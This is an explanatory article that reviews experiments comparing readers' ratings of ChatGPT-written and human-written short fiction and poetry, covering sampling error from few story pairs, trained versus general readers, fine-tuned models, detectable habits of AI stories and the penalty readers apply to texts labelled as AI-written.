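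The texts therefore contain detectable signs of AI authorship, which software such as StoryScope, a system for detecting AI-written fiction, can also find. Hancock's team proposed giving AI a recognizable accent so that people could identify it as easily as they identify a speaker from another region. Frequent ChatGPT users may already recognize such an accent in its writing, at least until OpenAI changes the model, but most other readers apparently don't.

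This matters for the authors accused in Marketplace's report. Agreement among many readers that a book sounds like ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote it, because readers who share a bad rule will agree even when they're wrong. Even a skilled accuser has a harder task than the Villanova participants, who knew that ChatGPT had written one story in every pair. If 50 books in 1,000 are by AI and a reader judges either kind correctly 90% of the time, that reader will catch 45 of the AI books but also accuse 95 human authors, so about two thirds of the accusations will be false.

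## Does the preference hold beyond three pairs of stories?

The preference holds only in part. In experiments with other stories, general readers who don't know who wrote them tend to like short AI fiction about as much as human fiction, or slightly more. Trained writers have mostly preferred the human versions, except when researchers had further trained a model on one author's books. The Villanova experiment can't establish any of this alone, because its 1,682 readers judged only three human stories and three by ChatGPT.

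### Why more readers don't make up for few stories

If Sears and Weisberg happened to choose three weak human stories, or three good but difficult ones, ChatGPT's stories would have scored higher even if most human fiction is better. Recruiting more readers would show more precisely how much people prefer these three ChatGPT stories to these three human ones, but not whether they would prefer ChatGPT's story in another pair.

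Statisticians treat both the stories and the readers in such an experiment as samples. Suppose the average human story scores 100 and that, with unlimited readers, ChatGPT would lead by 14 points in the first pair and 5 in the second, and trail by 1 in the third. Its average lead would be 6 points, about what the Villanova readers gave ChatGPT on quality, but without the first pair it would be only 2.

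The margin of error for a sample of three such pairs is about 19 points, so the true average over all the stories the researchers might have chosen could be anywhere from a 13-point human lead to a 25-point ChatGPT lead. The margin of error from the choice of readers is only about 3 points, assuming, as before, that ratings have a standard deviation of 30% of the average.

The two kinds of chance add up as follows:

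variance of the measured lead = (variance between pairs ÷ number of pairs) + (4 × variance between readers ÷ number of readers)

In the example, the first term is 57 ÷ 3, or 19, and the second is 4 × 900 ÷ 1,682, or about 2.1. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or 4.6 points. Ten times as many readers would cut the second term to 0.2, but the standard error would still be 4.4. Thirty pairs with the original 1,682 readers would reduce the standard error to 2.0, even though each story would have only 28 readers.

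A steady lead across all three pairs would be more convincing than a lead that came mostly from one. The abstract of *Bot or not* and the news reports give only overall averages, so it isn't clear which occurred. Even a steady lead would be hard to prove with only three pairs. If ChatGPT's true lead were exactly 6 points in every pair, chance differences among the roughly 280 readers of each story would still make the three measured leads vary by 2 or 3 points. A calculation that treated the pairs as a sample would then typically give a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as the lead.

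Results do vary this much with real texts. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people rated the quality of ten pairs of survey answers, each with one answer by an AI and one by a person. They saw no difference in six pairs, favoured the AI in three and favoured the person in one. The human answers that were rated lower were informal, with typos and unfinished sentences. A researcher who picked three of the ten pairs at random would have a 53% chance of getting at least one that favoured the AI and none that favoured the person, and a 12.5% chance of the reverse.

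Fiction experiments have disagreed in a similar way. In 2024 Haoran Chu, a public relations professor at the University of Florida, and a co-author, Liu, published an experiment similar to Villanova's. Live Science reported that ChatGPT and a human author each wrote versions of similar stories, which readers saw with an author label. As at Villanova, people rated stories lower when the label named AI, whether ChatGPT or the human had written them.

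University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) described ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as the human ones. Hamilton, who wrote about the work for the university, reported that readers found them about as persuasive but were less transported by them. Chu said that AI "does not write like a master writer", at least for now. The label had a similar effect in both experiments, but the results for the texts themselves differed, perhaps because the experiments used different stories or different versions of ChatGPT.

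### Experiments with more stories

Using many more stories gives a better test. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 200, half by German university students and half by ChatGPT. Each student had 50 minutes to write the most entertaining story they could in at most 400 words, on a set subject such as "a creative saleswoman". ChatGPT received the same 100 subjects and the same word limit.

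The researchers then recruited 380 adults through Prolific to read one story each. They didn't mention AI until the end of the questionnaire, so the ratings were blind. Each story had only about two readers. This is a good way to use a limited number of readers because differences between stories add to the spread of ratings, so the usual margin of error covers nearly all the chance variation from choosing both stories and readers.

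The students' stories transported readers slightly more, averaging 4.90 on a seven-point scale against 4.65 for ChatGPT's. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to two fifths. ChatGPT's stories therefore scored about 5% lower than the students', whereas at Villanova they scored 8% higher than the human ones. Readers enjoyed the two kinds of story about equally (4.89 for the students, 4.94 for ChatGPT) and found them equally thought-provoking and novel.

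The evidence for a difference in transportation is weak. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 4% of the time, and the researchers compared four measures, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. But even if the gap is due to chance, the experiment found no evidence that ChatGPT's stories were more absorbing.

Appel and colleagues attributed the gap to pronouns. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. First-person pronouns made up 2.8% of the words in the students' stories and 0.2% in ChatGPT's, which suggests that ChatGPT almost never used a first-person narrator. Stories with more pronouns transported readers more, and in the statistical model this accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap. Asking ChatGPT to write in the first person might therefore remove much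 of its disadvantage, though nobody in this experiment tried it.

Length is another possible explanation. The students' stories averaged 406 words, slightly over the limit, while ChatGPT's averaged 318. The researchers found no reliable sign that length caused the gap, but almost every student story was longer than almost every ChatGPT story, so it is hard to separate the effects of length and authorship. They estimated that length accounted for 0.15 points of the gap, plus or minus about half a point, a range that includes both none of the gap and all of it.

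Appel and colleagues suggest that readers' enjoyment of AI fiction may also depend partly on genre. They contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green, in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than stories by graduate students.

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, compared four endings for each of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers, keeping the opening the same. The first ending was the author's own. ChatGPT-4 wrote the second after seeing only the first half of the story, and the third with detailed instructions. For the fourth, people edited or rewrote ChatGPT's text. 58 judges with backgrounds in literature or creative writing ranked the four endings of every story without knowing where each had come from.

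An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. Over the 25 stories, the average totals were 145.0 for the collaborations, 139.6 for the authors' own endings, 134.6 for ChatGPT given detailed instructions and 130.7 for ChatGPT given only the first half. These differences are tiny. On average, the author's own ending finished about an eighth of a place above the one ChatGPT wrote from only the first half. Only the gap between the collaborations and ChatGPT given only the first half was clearly larger than chance would produce.

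For a given kind of ending, the variance in scores across stories was about ten times the variance between the average scores of the four kinds. Disagreement among the judges caused some of the variance across stories, but probably less than a third. Over all 25 stories, ChatGPT's simplest endings scored lower on average than the authors' own. If all four kinds of ending vary about equally, a researcher who used only three of these stories would have found that ChatGPT's simplest endings scored higher about three times in ten.

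Reactions also varied in ways the averages don't show. The authors' own endings drew both the warmest and the harshest responses, while few judges strongly disliked the collaborations or were excited by them. In group discussions afterwards, some judges called the collaborations polished but unoriginal. Appel and colleagues had likewise expected opinions to vary more for the students' stories than for ChatGPT's, but they didn't find this. Their students all came from one degree programme, which may have made the human stories unusually alike.

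### ChatGPT against well-known authors

ChatGPT has also competed well with established authors in small or informal tests, so weak human competition may not explain its lead at Villanova.

In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy. One was by Alberto Moravia, from a collection published in 1954. ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two when prompted to imitate the plot and style of Moravia's story. The volunteers didn't know that any of the texts were by AI, though at least two knew that Farrell studied the subject, and one of these identified both ChatGPT stories.

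Eighteen of the 20 volunteers rated every story. On average, they gave Moravia's story 6.83 out of 10 and ChatGPT's two stories 7.33 and 7.42. With only 18 people and a standard deviation of about two points, a gap of about half a point could easily be due to chance. The first-place votes are no stronger evidence of a preference. ChatGPT's stories received 16 of the 22 first places, counting ties, or 73%, but readers choosing at random would have given them 67%, since ChatGPT wrote two of the three stories.

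In their comments, readers praised Moravia's humour and characters but often found the story slow or wordy. They called ChatGPT's stories fluid and moving, and sometimes clichéd or preachy. None mentioned the grammatical errors and English-sounding phrases that Farrell had found in the same ChatGPT stories in earlier work with translators and translation students. People reading for pleasure may not care about faults that a language professional would mark.

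The novelist Mark Lawrence's test, reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025), had far more readers but looser controls. Visitors to his blog rated eight very short fantasy stories, four by ChatGPT and four by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them. ChatGPT's stories scored higher on average, and one of them was the readers' favourite.

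PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* put the number of voters at 964 and the length of each story at about 350 words. Lawrence gave higher figures, with about 3,000 votes on who wrote the first story and 1,129 ratings of the last, so PC Gamer may have used an earlier count. Most people who started the test didn't finish it. Those who did may have had more patience with very short fiction than those who left, or liked the early stories more. Visitors also guessed whether each story was by AI, so their suspicions could have affected their ratings.

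Lawrence also pointed out that the four authors mainly write long novels, and that AI does best at very short fiction. Lawrence chose that length to find the point at which AI begins to compete with people. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall. The reversal may mean that ChatGPT has improved, but the stories were also different, and with four on each side, a couple of unusually good or bad ones could have caused it.

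The two tests make it less likely that general readers prefer ChatGPT's stories only when the human-written ones are by amateurs, but neither shows that ChatGPT writes better fiction than Moravia or Hobb.

### General readers and trained writers

Readers' background seems to matter more than the human author's fame. The best evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which trained writers and general readers evaluated the same pairs of texts.

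They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors, from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, which consisted of 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of its style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. This produced 150 pairs of passages, each with one by a human and one by AI.

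The 28 writers then judged pairs that didn't include their own work, and 516 college-educated adults from the United States and Britain judged them too. Nobody knew who had written which passage. For each pair, readers either chose the better-written passage or compared both with a real extract by the author and chose the one closer in style. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

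They then repeated the comparison with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, which changes how it writes even without special instructions. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn those descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the original passages they had based the writing tasks on from the training.

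Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passages, and one below 1 means they favoured the human passages. The table gives the ratios and the share of choices that went to AI. The paper reports those shares for the fine-tuned models, and the shares for the prompted models are calculated from the ratios.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
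|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% (ratio 0.13) | 58% (ratio 1.87) |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because each is the square of the ordinary odds. When 70% of choices go to the AI passage, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.3, for the AI passage and 30 to 70, or 0.43, for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.4. The paper describes the trained writers' ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but these writers chose the human passage as better written a little under three times as often as the AI one. That is still a strong preference.

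The 57% for general readers is the best outside support for the Villanova result on quality. It comes from 150 pairs and is close to the 55% estimated earlier from ChatGPT's 6% lead in the Villanova experiment. Its published margin of error accounts for differences between readers but not between passages. This matters little with 150 pairs, because even if AI's share of the choices typically varied by 20 percentage points from pair to pair, the standard error from the choice of pairs would be under 2 points.

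General readers agreed very little, though. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. So 57% is a slight preference among people with very different tastes, and in most pairs, each story probably had many supporters. Careless answers would also lower agreement. If many readers clicked at random, they pulled the average towards 50%, and the attentive readers' preference for AI was stronger than 57%.

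The trained writers may have preferred the human passages because they noticed real faults in the AI ones. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said the trained writers disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and prose that felt generic, while general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow. But these writers were also judging work by people with the same kind of education. Writing programmes may teach students to write in certain ways and to admire writing of that kind, and the experiment had no separate group of expert judges, such as editors or critics, who might not share those tastes.

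Shared taste is a less complete explanation once the fine-tuned models are considered. The same trained writers, comparing AI passages with work from the same pool of human authors, now chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time. Fine-tuning removed much of what they had disliked in the prompted passages, and also what detection software was picking up. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

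The effect of fine-tuning varied by author. With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality choices for 28 of the 30 authors. Compared with prompting, AI's share of those choices rose for 24 authors, and the change ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46. An experiment with only three authors could easily have given the wrong impression of how much fine-tuning helps.

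Dhillon named Tony Tulathimutte as an author whose style the model still could not copy well, and suggested that there were too few of his books to train it on. The paper's analysis gives that explanation little support, because the amount of training text had almost no relationship with how often readers preferred the AI passage. Dhillon also suggested that Tulathimutte's internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to imitate, which seems a more likely explanation.

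This experiment tested prose more than storytelling, because the instructions specified what each passage should contain and left the models and human writers little to invent. The fine-tuned models had an advantage over the human writers, since they had trained on an author's complete works while the writers had 20 extracts and whatever they had read before. Sears and Weisberg reportedly used ChatGPT, with no mention of fine-tuning, so their results are better compared with those for the prompted models.

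Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI aren't a random sample, but they also showed a slight preference for AI writing.

### What explains the different results?

The experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. The table leaves out the fine-tuned models.

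| Experiment | Length of text | Human authors | Readers | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | About 320 to 410 words | Students | 380 general readers | GPT-3.5 | Human stories slightly more absorbing, equal enjoyment |
| Asano and Bastos | Second half of a short piece | Professionals and amateurs | 58 readers with literary backgrounds | GPT-4 | Human endings slightly ahead of ChatGPT's, close to chance |
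| Farrell | 1,331 to 1,807 words | Moravia | 18 library volunteers | GPT-4o | ChatGPT slightly ahead, within chance |
| Lawrence | About 350 words | Four fantasy novelists | 1,000 or more blog readers | ChatGPT in 2025 | ChatGPT ahead |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers | Up to 450 words | Trained writers | 516 general readers | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | AI chosen as better written 57% of the time |
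| Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers | Up to 450 words | Trained writers | 28 trained writers | The same three | AI chosen as better written 27% of the time |
| *Bot or not* | Not reported | Not reported | 1,682 general readers | ChatGPT, version not reported | ChatGPT 6% ahead on quality and 8% on absorption |

General readers put ChatGPT's stories slightly ahead of those by Moravia and the fantasy novelists, but liked them no better than those by the German students, who had under an hour to write and no professional experience. The human writers' skill doesn't explain this pattern, because if it did, ChatGPT should have done best against the students.

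The model version is a better explanation. The students competed against GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, and general readers leaned towards AI in all the later experiments. This fits the change between Lawrence's two tests. But the experiment with students was also the only one in German, and one of only two in which each reader saw a single story, so the model's age may not be the whole reason.

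The effect of the reader's training is better established, because Chakrabarty's two groups judged the same passages. The Japanese judges, who also had literary backgrounds, ranked ChatGPT's endings only slightly below the authors' own. They were a more mixed group than the 28 American writers. Every ending they read also followed a human-written opening, which may have helped ChatGPT match the style.

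ChatGPT's lead on quality in the Villanova experiment therefore looks typical for general readers of short texts. Its lead on absorption has less support, because both Appel and colleagues and Chu and Liu found that human stories transported readers more. Those experiments used older models. In the later experiments in the table, readers said which text they liked or thought was better, but their absorption wasn't measured. Newer models may write more absorbing stories, or Sears and Weisberg may have chosen three pairs in which ChatGPT did unusually well.

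None of these texts was much longer than 1,800 words, so the experiments don't show how readers would judge a novel. Lawrence expected human authors to win easily with novellas of 20,000 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models couldn't yet keep a plot coherent over many thousands of words, but thought they would eventually be able to. Both judgements concern models from 2025 or earlier and may already be out of date.

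The ChatGPT stories in the Villanova experiment are probably also out of date. Appel and colleagues generated theirs in September 2023 and published in late 2025. Farrell tested readers in January 2025, Asano and Bastos did so in the summer of 2024, and both papers appeared in 2026. If Sears and Weisberg had a similar delay of one to two years, ChatGPT wrote their stories between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when GPT-4o was its standard model. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model in December 2026, came out in November, three months after their paper.

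Newer models probably do at least as well with general readers, if the trend since GPT-3.5 has continued, although progress in other tasks doesn't guarantee better fiction. Trained writers' opinions are harder to predict. They strongly preferred human prose to the output of three models from 2024, but fine-tuning one of those models reversed that preference.

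## Why might readers prefer ChatGPT's versions?

Weisberg thinks readers preferred ChatGPT's stories because they had less to work out. ChatGPT's stories usually stated their themes, while the human stories left readers to infer them. For example, a ChatGPT story about a daughter who comes home might end with the narrator observing that forgiveness takes longer than anger, while a human one might end with her father setting out a second cup.

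Il Foglio likewise reports, as a result of the study, that AI texts are often easier to understand, but the abstract of *Bot or not* mentions only ratings of quality and absorption, not clarity. Weisberg comments in The Star that people underestimate AI, but this refers to wrong guesses about authorship, not higher ratings.

Sears and Weisberg did not test the explanation about themes. A test would have needed stories that differed only in how openly they stated their themes. The ChatGPT and human stories presumably also differed in plot, characters, vocabulary and endings, any of which could have produced the higher ratings. Weisberg knows all six stories, so the observation about their themes is credible, but its link to the ratings is a hypothesis.

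### From easier reading to higher ratings

According to one account in psychology, readers could rate a story higher because it is easy to read and understand, a quality called processing fluency. If a narrator says outright that a woman has forgiven her father, the reader doesn't have to work this out from three earlier scenes, so reading takes less effort. Easy reading feels slightly pleasant, though people seldom notice the feeling or know where it comes from. When asked how good the story was, they rely on a general impression that includes it, and attribute the feeling to the story's quality.

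Absorption could rise more directly. A reader who stops to work out who is speaking briefly stops paying attention to the story, and questionnaires on transportation include questions about attention.

The effect of clarity is hard to separate from that of better craft, because clear writing is part of craft. But researchers could test whether ChatGPT's stories would keep their lead over human stories that were equally easy to read. They could edit each of the six stories into two versions, one that states the theme and one that leaves it implied. If stated themes caused the lead, adding one should raise the ratings of a human story, cutting one should lower those of a ChatGPT story, and the lead should mostly disappear when the versions match. If ChatGPT invented better characters and events, its lead should remain after the editing. The edits would need care, since a clumsy cut could spoil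 an ending for reasons unrelated to clarity.

Researchers could also print the same story in a faint, cramped typeface. Any drop in ratings would have to come from the effort of reading, but this wouldn't show that effort explains the gap in ratings between ChatGPT's stories and those written by people. Having participants read the stories twice would be more informative. A difficult story gets easier the second time, so ChatGPT's lead should shrink if it comes from ease of reading, but there is no obvious reason for it to shrink if it comes from better characters.

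In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, trained writers mostly preferred human passages, while general readers leaned towards AI ones. This fits the fluency account, because people who read fiction for a living need less help with implied meaning and so gain less from having it spelled out. But they may also dislike being told what a story means, however easily they read it.

Prolific participants who expect questions about a story may also like being told its theme. Someone reading for pleasure would not have that reason to prefer a stated theme.

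### Poems that didn't make sense

Readers also seem to have rewarded simplicity in Porter and Machery's earlier poetry experiments, published in 2024. Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each.

In one experiment, 696 people rated ten of these poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's poems averaged about one point higher on a 7-point scale of overall quality. That gap is two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly three times the estimated quality lead of ChatGPT's stories at Villanova. Every ChatGPT poem scored higher than every human one.

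In the other experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether a human or ChatGPT had written each of ten poems and could explain their answers. They said some version of "doesn't make sense" in 144 explanations about human poems and 29 about ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery concluded that readers liked ChatGPT's poems more because they were easier to interpret, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The human poems included T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which satirizes a newspaper and compares its readers to a field of corn. By contrast, ChatGPT's poem in the style of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness.

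The comments show that readers struggled with the human poems, but the commenters were looking for signs of AI, which may have made them quicker to call a difficult line nonsense. Porter and Machery also didn't vary difficulty separately from the poems' other features. ChatGPT's biggest lead was on rhythm, and in the full set of 100 poems, 89% of its poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. Readers may have liked the rhyme as much as the plain meaning. Some of the human poems were also harder to read because they were centuries old, which isn't a problem with modern short stories.

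Originality was the one quality of the 14 on which ChatGPT's poems had no clear lead.

### How AI stories are built

Stories outside the Villanova experiment also spelled out their meaning. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with AI stories on the same premises.

The team had an AI model infer a writing prompt from each human story, then gave that prompt to five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt had six stories, except where models refused to write one, which happened 24 times. The total was 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

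The team used another model to compare a sample of the stories and generate questions whose answers might differ between human and AI stories, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. They merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, which they call features, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to answer all of them for every story. People checked 240 of the answers and agreed closely with the model (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

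Russell and colleagues then trained a program to tell human stories from AI stories using only these answers, and tested it on 8,262 stories from prompts not used in training. Its macro-F1 was 93.2% with the 257 features that concern storytelling rather than style, and 96.0% with all 304.

Macro-F1 is built from two rates. For human stories, precision is the share of the stories the program calls human that really are, and recall is the share of all the human stories that it finds. They combine as follows:

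F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for AI stories. This equal weighting matters because AI wrote five of every six test stories. A program that labeled every story AI-written would be right 83% of the time, but its F1 would be 91% for AI stories and zero for human ones, for a macro-F1 of about 45%.

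The program's success means that AI and human stories are told in consistently different ways, regardless of wording. The table shows some of the largest differences, as shares of all AI stories and all human stories.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
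| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Emotion named outright | 8% | 29% |

The first four rows fit Weisberg's account. A story is easy to follow when it has one plot line, a hero who resolves the conflict and a narrator who explains what it meant. Human authors also used more flashbacks and other jumps in time, which readers have to put in order.

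The last two rows suggest the opposite. "She was afraid" takes no effort to understand, whereas a tightening chest and a dimming lamp leave the reader to infer the fear. AI prose may not be simpler sentence by sentence either. Discover Magazine's *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI* describes research in which AI stories had longer sentences and paragraphs than human ones, though with strong links between ideas. And according to Appel and colleagues' analysis, ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing because they used few personal pronouns. ChatGPT probably does more to make a story's meaning clear than to make its sentences easy to read.

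Narrators explain the theme in 77% of AI stories but also in 52% of human ones, which limits how much this habit could explain in general. For stated themes alone to give AI stories an average lead of 6%, stating the theme would have to raise a story's rating by about 27%, which seems far too much. At Villanova, a 6% rise would be enough if all three ChatGPT stories stated their themes and none of the human ones did.

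If Weisberg is right about the cause, the three pairs may overstate ChatGPT's lead over human fiction in general. If the two percentages applied independently to the stories in each pair, the AI story would explain its theme and the human one would not in 37% of pairs. All three pairs would fit this pattern about one time in 20. This estimate is rough because Weisberg said "usually", and because characters, as well as narrators, can state a theme.

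Russell and colleagues collected no ratings from readers, so their results describe AI stories but don't show whether people enjoy them. A program can recognize the stories' habits whether or not readers like them, so those habits aren't proof of poor quality, contrary to the headline of 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The Villanova ratings suggest that many people don't mind one such habit, ending a story with a moral.

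The averages in the table also cover five models. The OpenAI model subverted expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other four, and tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous. ChatGPT's stories may therefore be a little less tidy than the averages suggest.

### Stories that offend nobody

Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the Villanova study, offered a different explanation. According to Il Foglio, he said that AI models learn to be a kind of average person, inoffensive and obliging, who can appeal to almost anyone.

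Readers might prefer ChatGPT's versions because of how developers train models. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then adjust it to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rated highly. Suppose ten judges mark two stories out of 10. All ten give the first story 7. Four give the second 10 and the other six give it 4, an average of 6.4. Training that aims for the highest average will favour the first story, even though four judges loved the second.

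Sears and Weisberg also compared averages, so stories of the first kind would do well in their experiment.

Jones tries to explain how ChatGPT came to write as it does, while Weisberg tries to explain how readers respond. They could both be right, since a clearly stated moral puts few people off. But only Jones's explanation implies that readers should disagree less about ChatGPT's stories than about human ones. Sears and Weisberg could check this by comparing the spread of ratings in each group. Other experiments offer mixed support. Asano and Bastos's judges disagreed more about human writing than about collaborations with ChatGPT, but Appel and colleagues found no such difference.

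### The lighthouse keeper

A model that consistently writes what most people accept may also write the same things repeatedly. Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. According to *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 51.2% of the 20,000 stories contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% contained "keeper" and 26.5% contained the name Elias. At least one of 11 recurring words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

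Lighthouses are not typical of fiction, so "average" isn't quite the right word for this. They were much rarer in the published fiction that Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison. They were also rare in the training data of OLMo, the only one of the four models whose data is open. Of 78,958 stories used in the later stages of its training, only 3.9% contained any of the 11 words.

Later training can still turn a model's slight preference into a strong one. For example, a model might learn 97 settings, with a probability of 4% for a lighthouse and 1% for each of the others. If later training favours the most likely choices, in effect cubing each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, the lighthouse's probability rises to 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this happened. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that later training may favour familiar, broadly acceptable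 patterns, which is close to Jones's idea, but they leave it for others to test.

Their models were mostly small, cheap versions, and the requests gave no details about what to write. ChatGPT had at least a theme for each Villanova story, so there is no reason to expect three lighthouse stories. But more detailed prompts don't remove the sameness. Russell and colleagues gave larger models a separate premise for every story, and the five models' stories still resembled one another in structure more than they resembled human ones.

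The human stories were also more varied. On average, they lay about a fifth farther from the centre of their group than a model's stories did from theirs. Russell and colleagues also report that the human story was the rarest of the six on the same prompt 58% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. That figure is less convincing because they measured rarity by the distance to the most similar stories in the whole collection. AI stories outnumbered human ones five to one, so an AI story had many more potential neighbours. The study also compared thousands of human authors with single models, and stories by a single human author would look repetitive too.

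Similarities among ChatGPT's stories need not spoil any single one, because a reader notices them only after reading several. Someone who has never read about Elias the lighthouse keeper has no reason to be tired of him and may find him charming.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model and gave others none. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike. The experiment involved 300 writers and eight-sentence stories, according to the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*. People wrote all the stories, so the experiment tested the effect of AI ideas, not the quality of ChatGPT's own fiction.

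The Villanova design could not measure this drawback because each reader in Study 1 read only one story. Suppose a reader's first ChatGPT story scores 6 points above a human one, and each further ChatGPT story scores 2 points lower than the last as ChatGPT's habits become familiar, while scores for human stories by different authors stay the same. ChatGPT's lead would be gone by the fourth story. The two averages would be equal over seven stories, and the human average would be 3 points higher over ten. An experiment with one story per reader would record only the initial 6-point lead, however many readers it had.

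The rate of decline here is made up, and the real rate could be zero. Many people enjoy the familiarity of reading one detective novel after another by the same author. Researchers could test this by giving some readers ten stories by ChatGPT and others ten stories by ten different people, then comparing ratings of the first and last stories.

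## Why does the same story score lower when it is said to be by AI?

Readers who see an AI label find the same story less authentic and assume less work went into it, and either belief could lower their ratings. Some also object to AI writing on principle. The drop is well established, but its cause is still unclear because researchers have mostly asked readers for their impressions and rarely varied one possible cause at a time.

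### Sixteen experiments with one result

Raj, Berg and Seamans, who work at three American business schools, published *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. The paper reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024.

Each participant read one poem or short piece of fiction. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". ChatGPT wrote the texts in every experiment but the last, so the human label was nearly always false.

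The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports a drop of 0.24 standard deviations, which was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. With a gap that size, a random reader shown the human label gives a higher rating than a random reader shown the AI label about 57% of the time.

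That 6.2% penalty is about twice the 3% found in the Villanova experiment. If the Villanova readers had marked AI-labelled stories down by 6.2%, ChatGPT's 6% lead on quality would have disappeared with correct labels, and its 8% lead on absorption would have shrunk to about 2%. The Villanova figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true penalties may differ by less than this.

Raj and colleagues spent most of their experiments trying to make the penalty smaller. The table shows what they changed.

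| What changed | Readers | Effect on the label penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First- or third-person narration | 1,342 for poems, 2,753 for stories | Larger for first-person poems, on enjoyment only; no reliable difference for stories |
| Poetry or prose, and emotional tone | 2,755 | No reliable difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2,739 and 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in the first experiment, but not in the second |
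| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | 3,590 | No reliable difference |
| First reading an article about AI's abilities | 1,526 | No reliable difference |
| Describing the AI in human terms, with a name and gender | 1,799, 864, 909 and 908 | Larger in one experiment, no reliable difference in three |
| Saying that a person and an AI worked together | 1,799, 856, 665 and 1,572 | About as large as for AI alone |

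In the first experiment, average enjoyment of stories with human characters fell from 5.11 to 4.73 on a 7-point scale when readers saw the AI label, while enjoyment of stories with alien characters stayed at about 4.55. This difference did not appear in the second, larger experiment. It may have been chance, since a few variations will appear to work by chance when researchers try this many. There is therefore little reason to explain it by saying that no human author has lived as an alien either.

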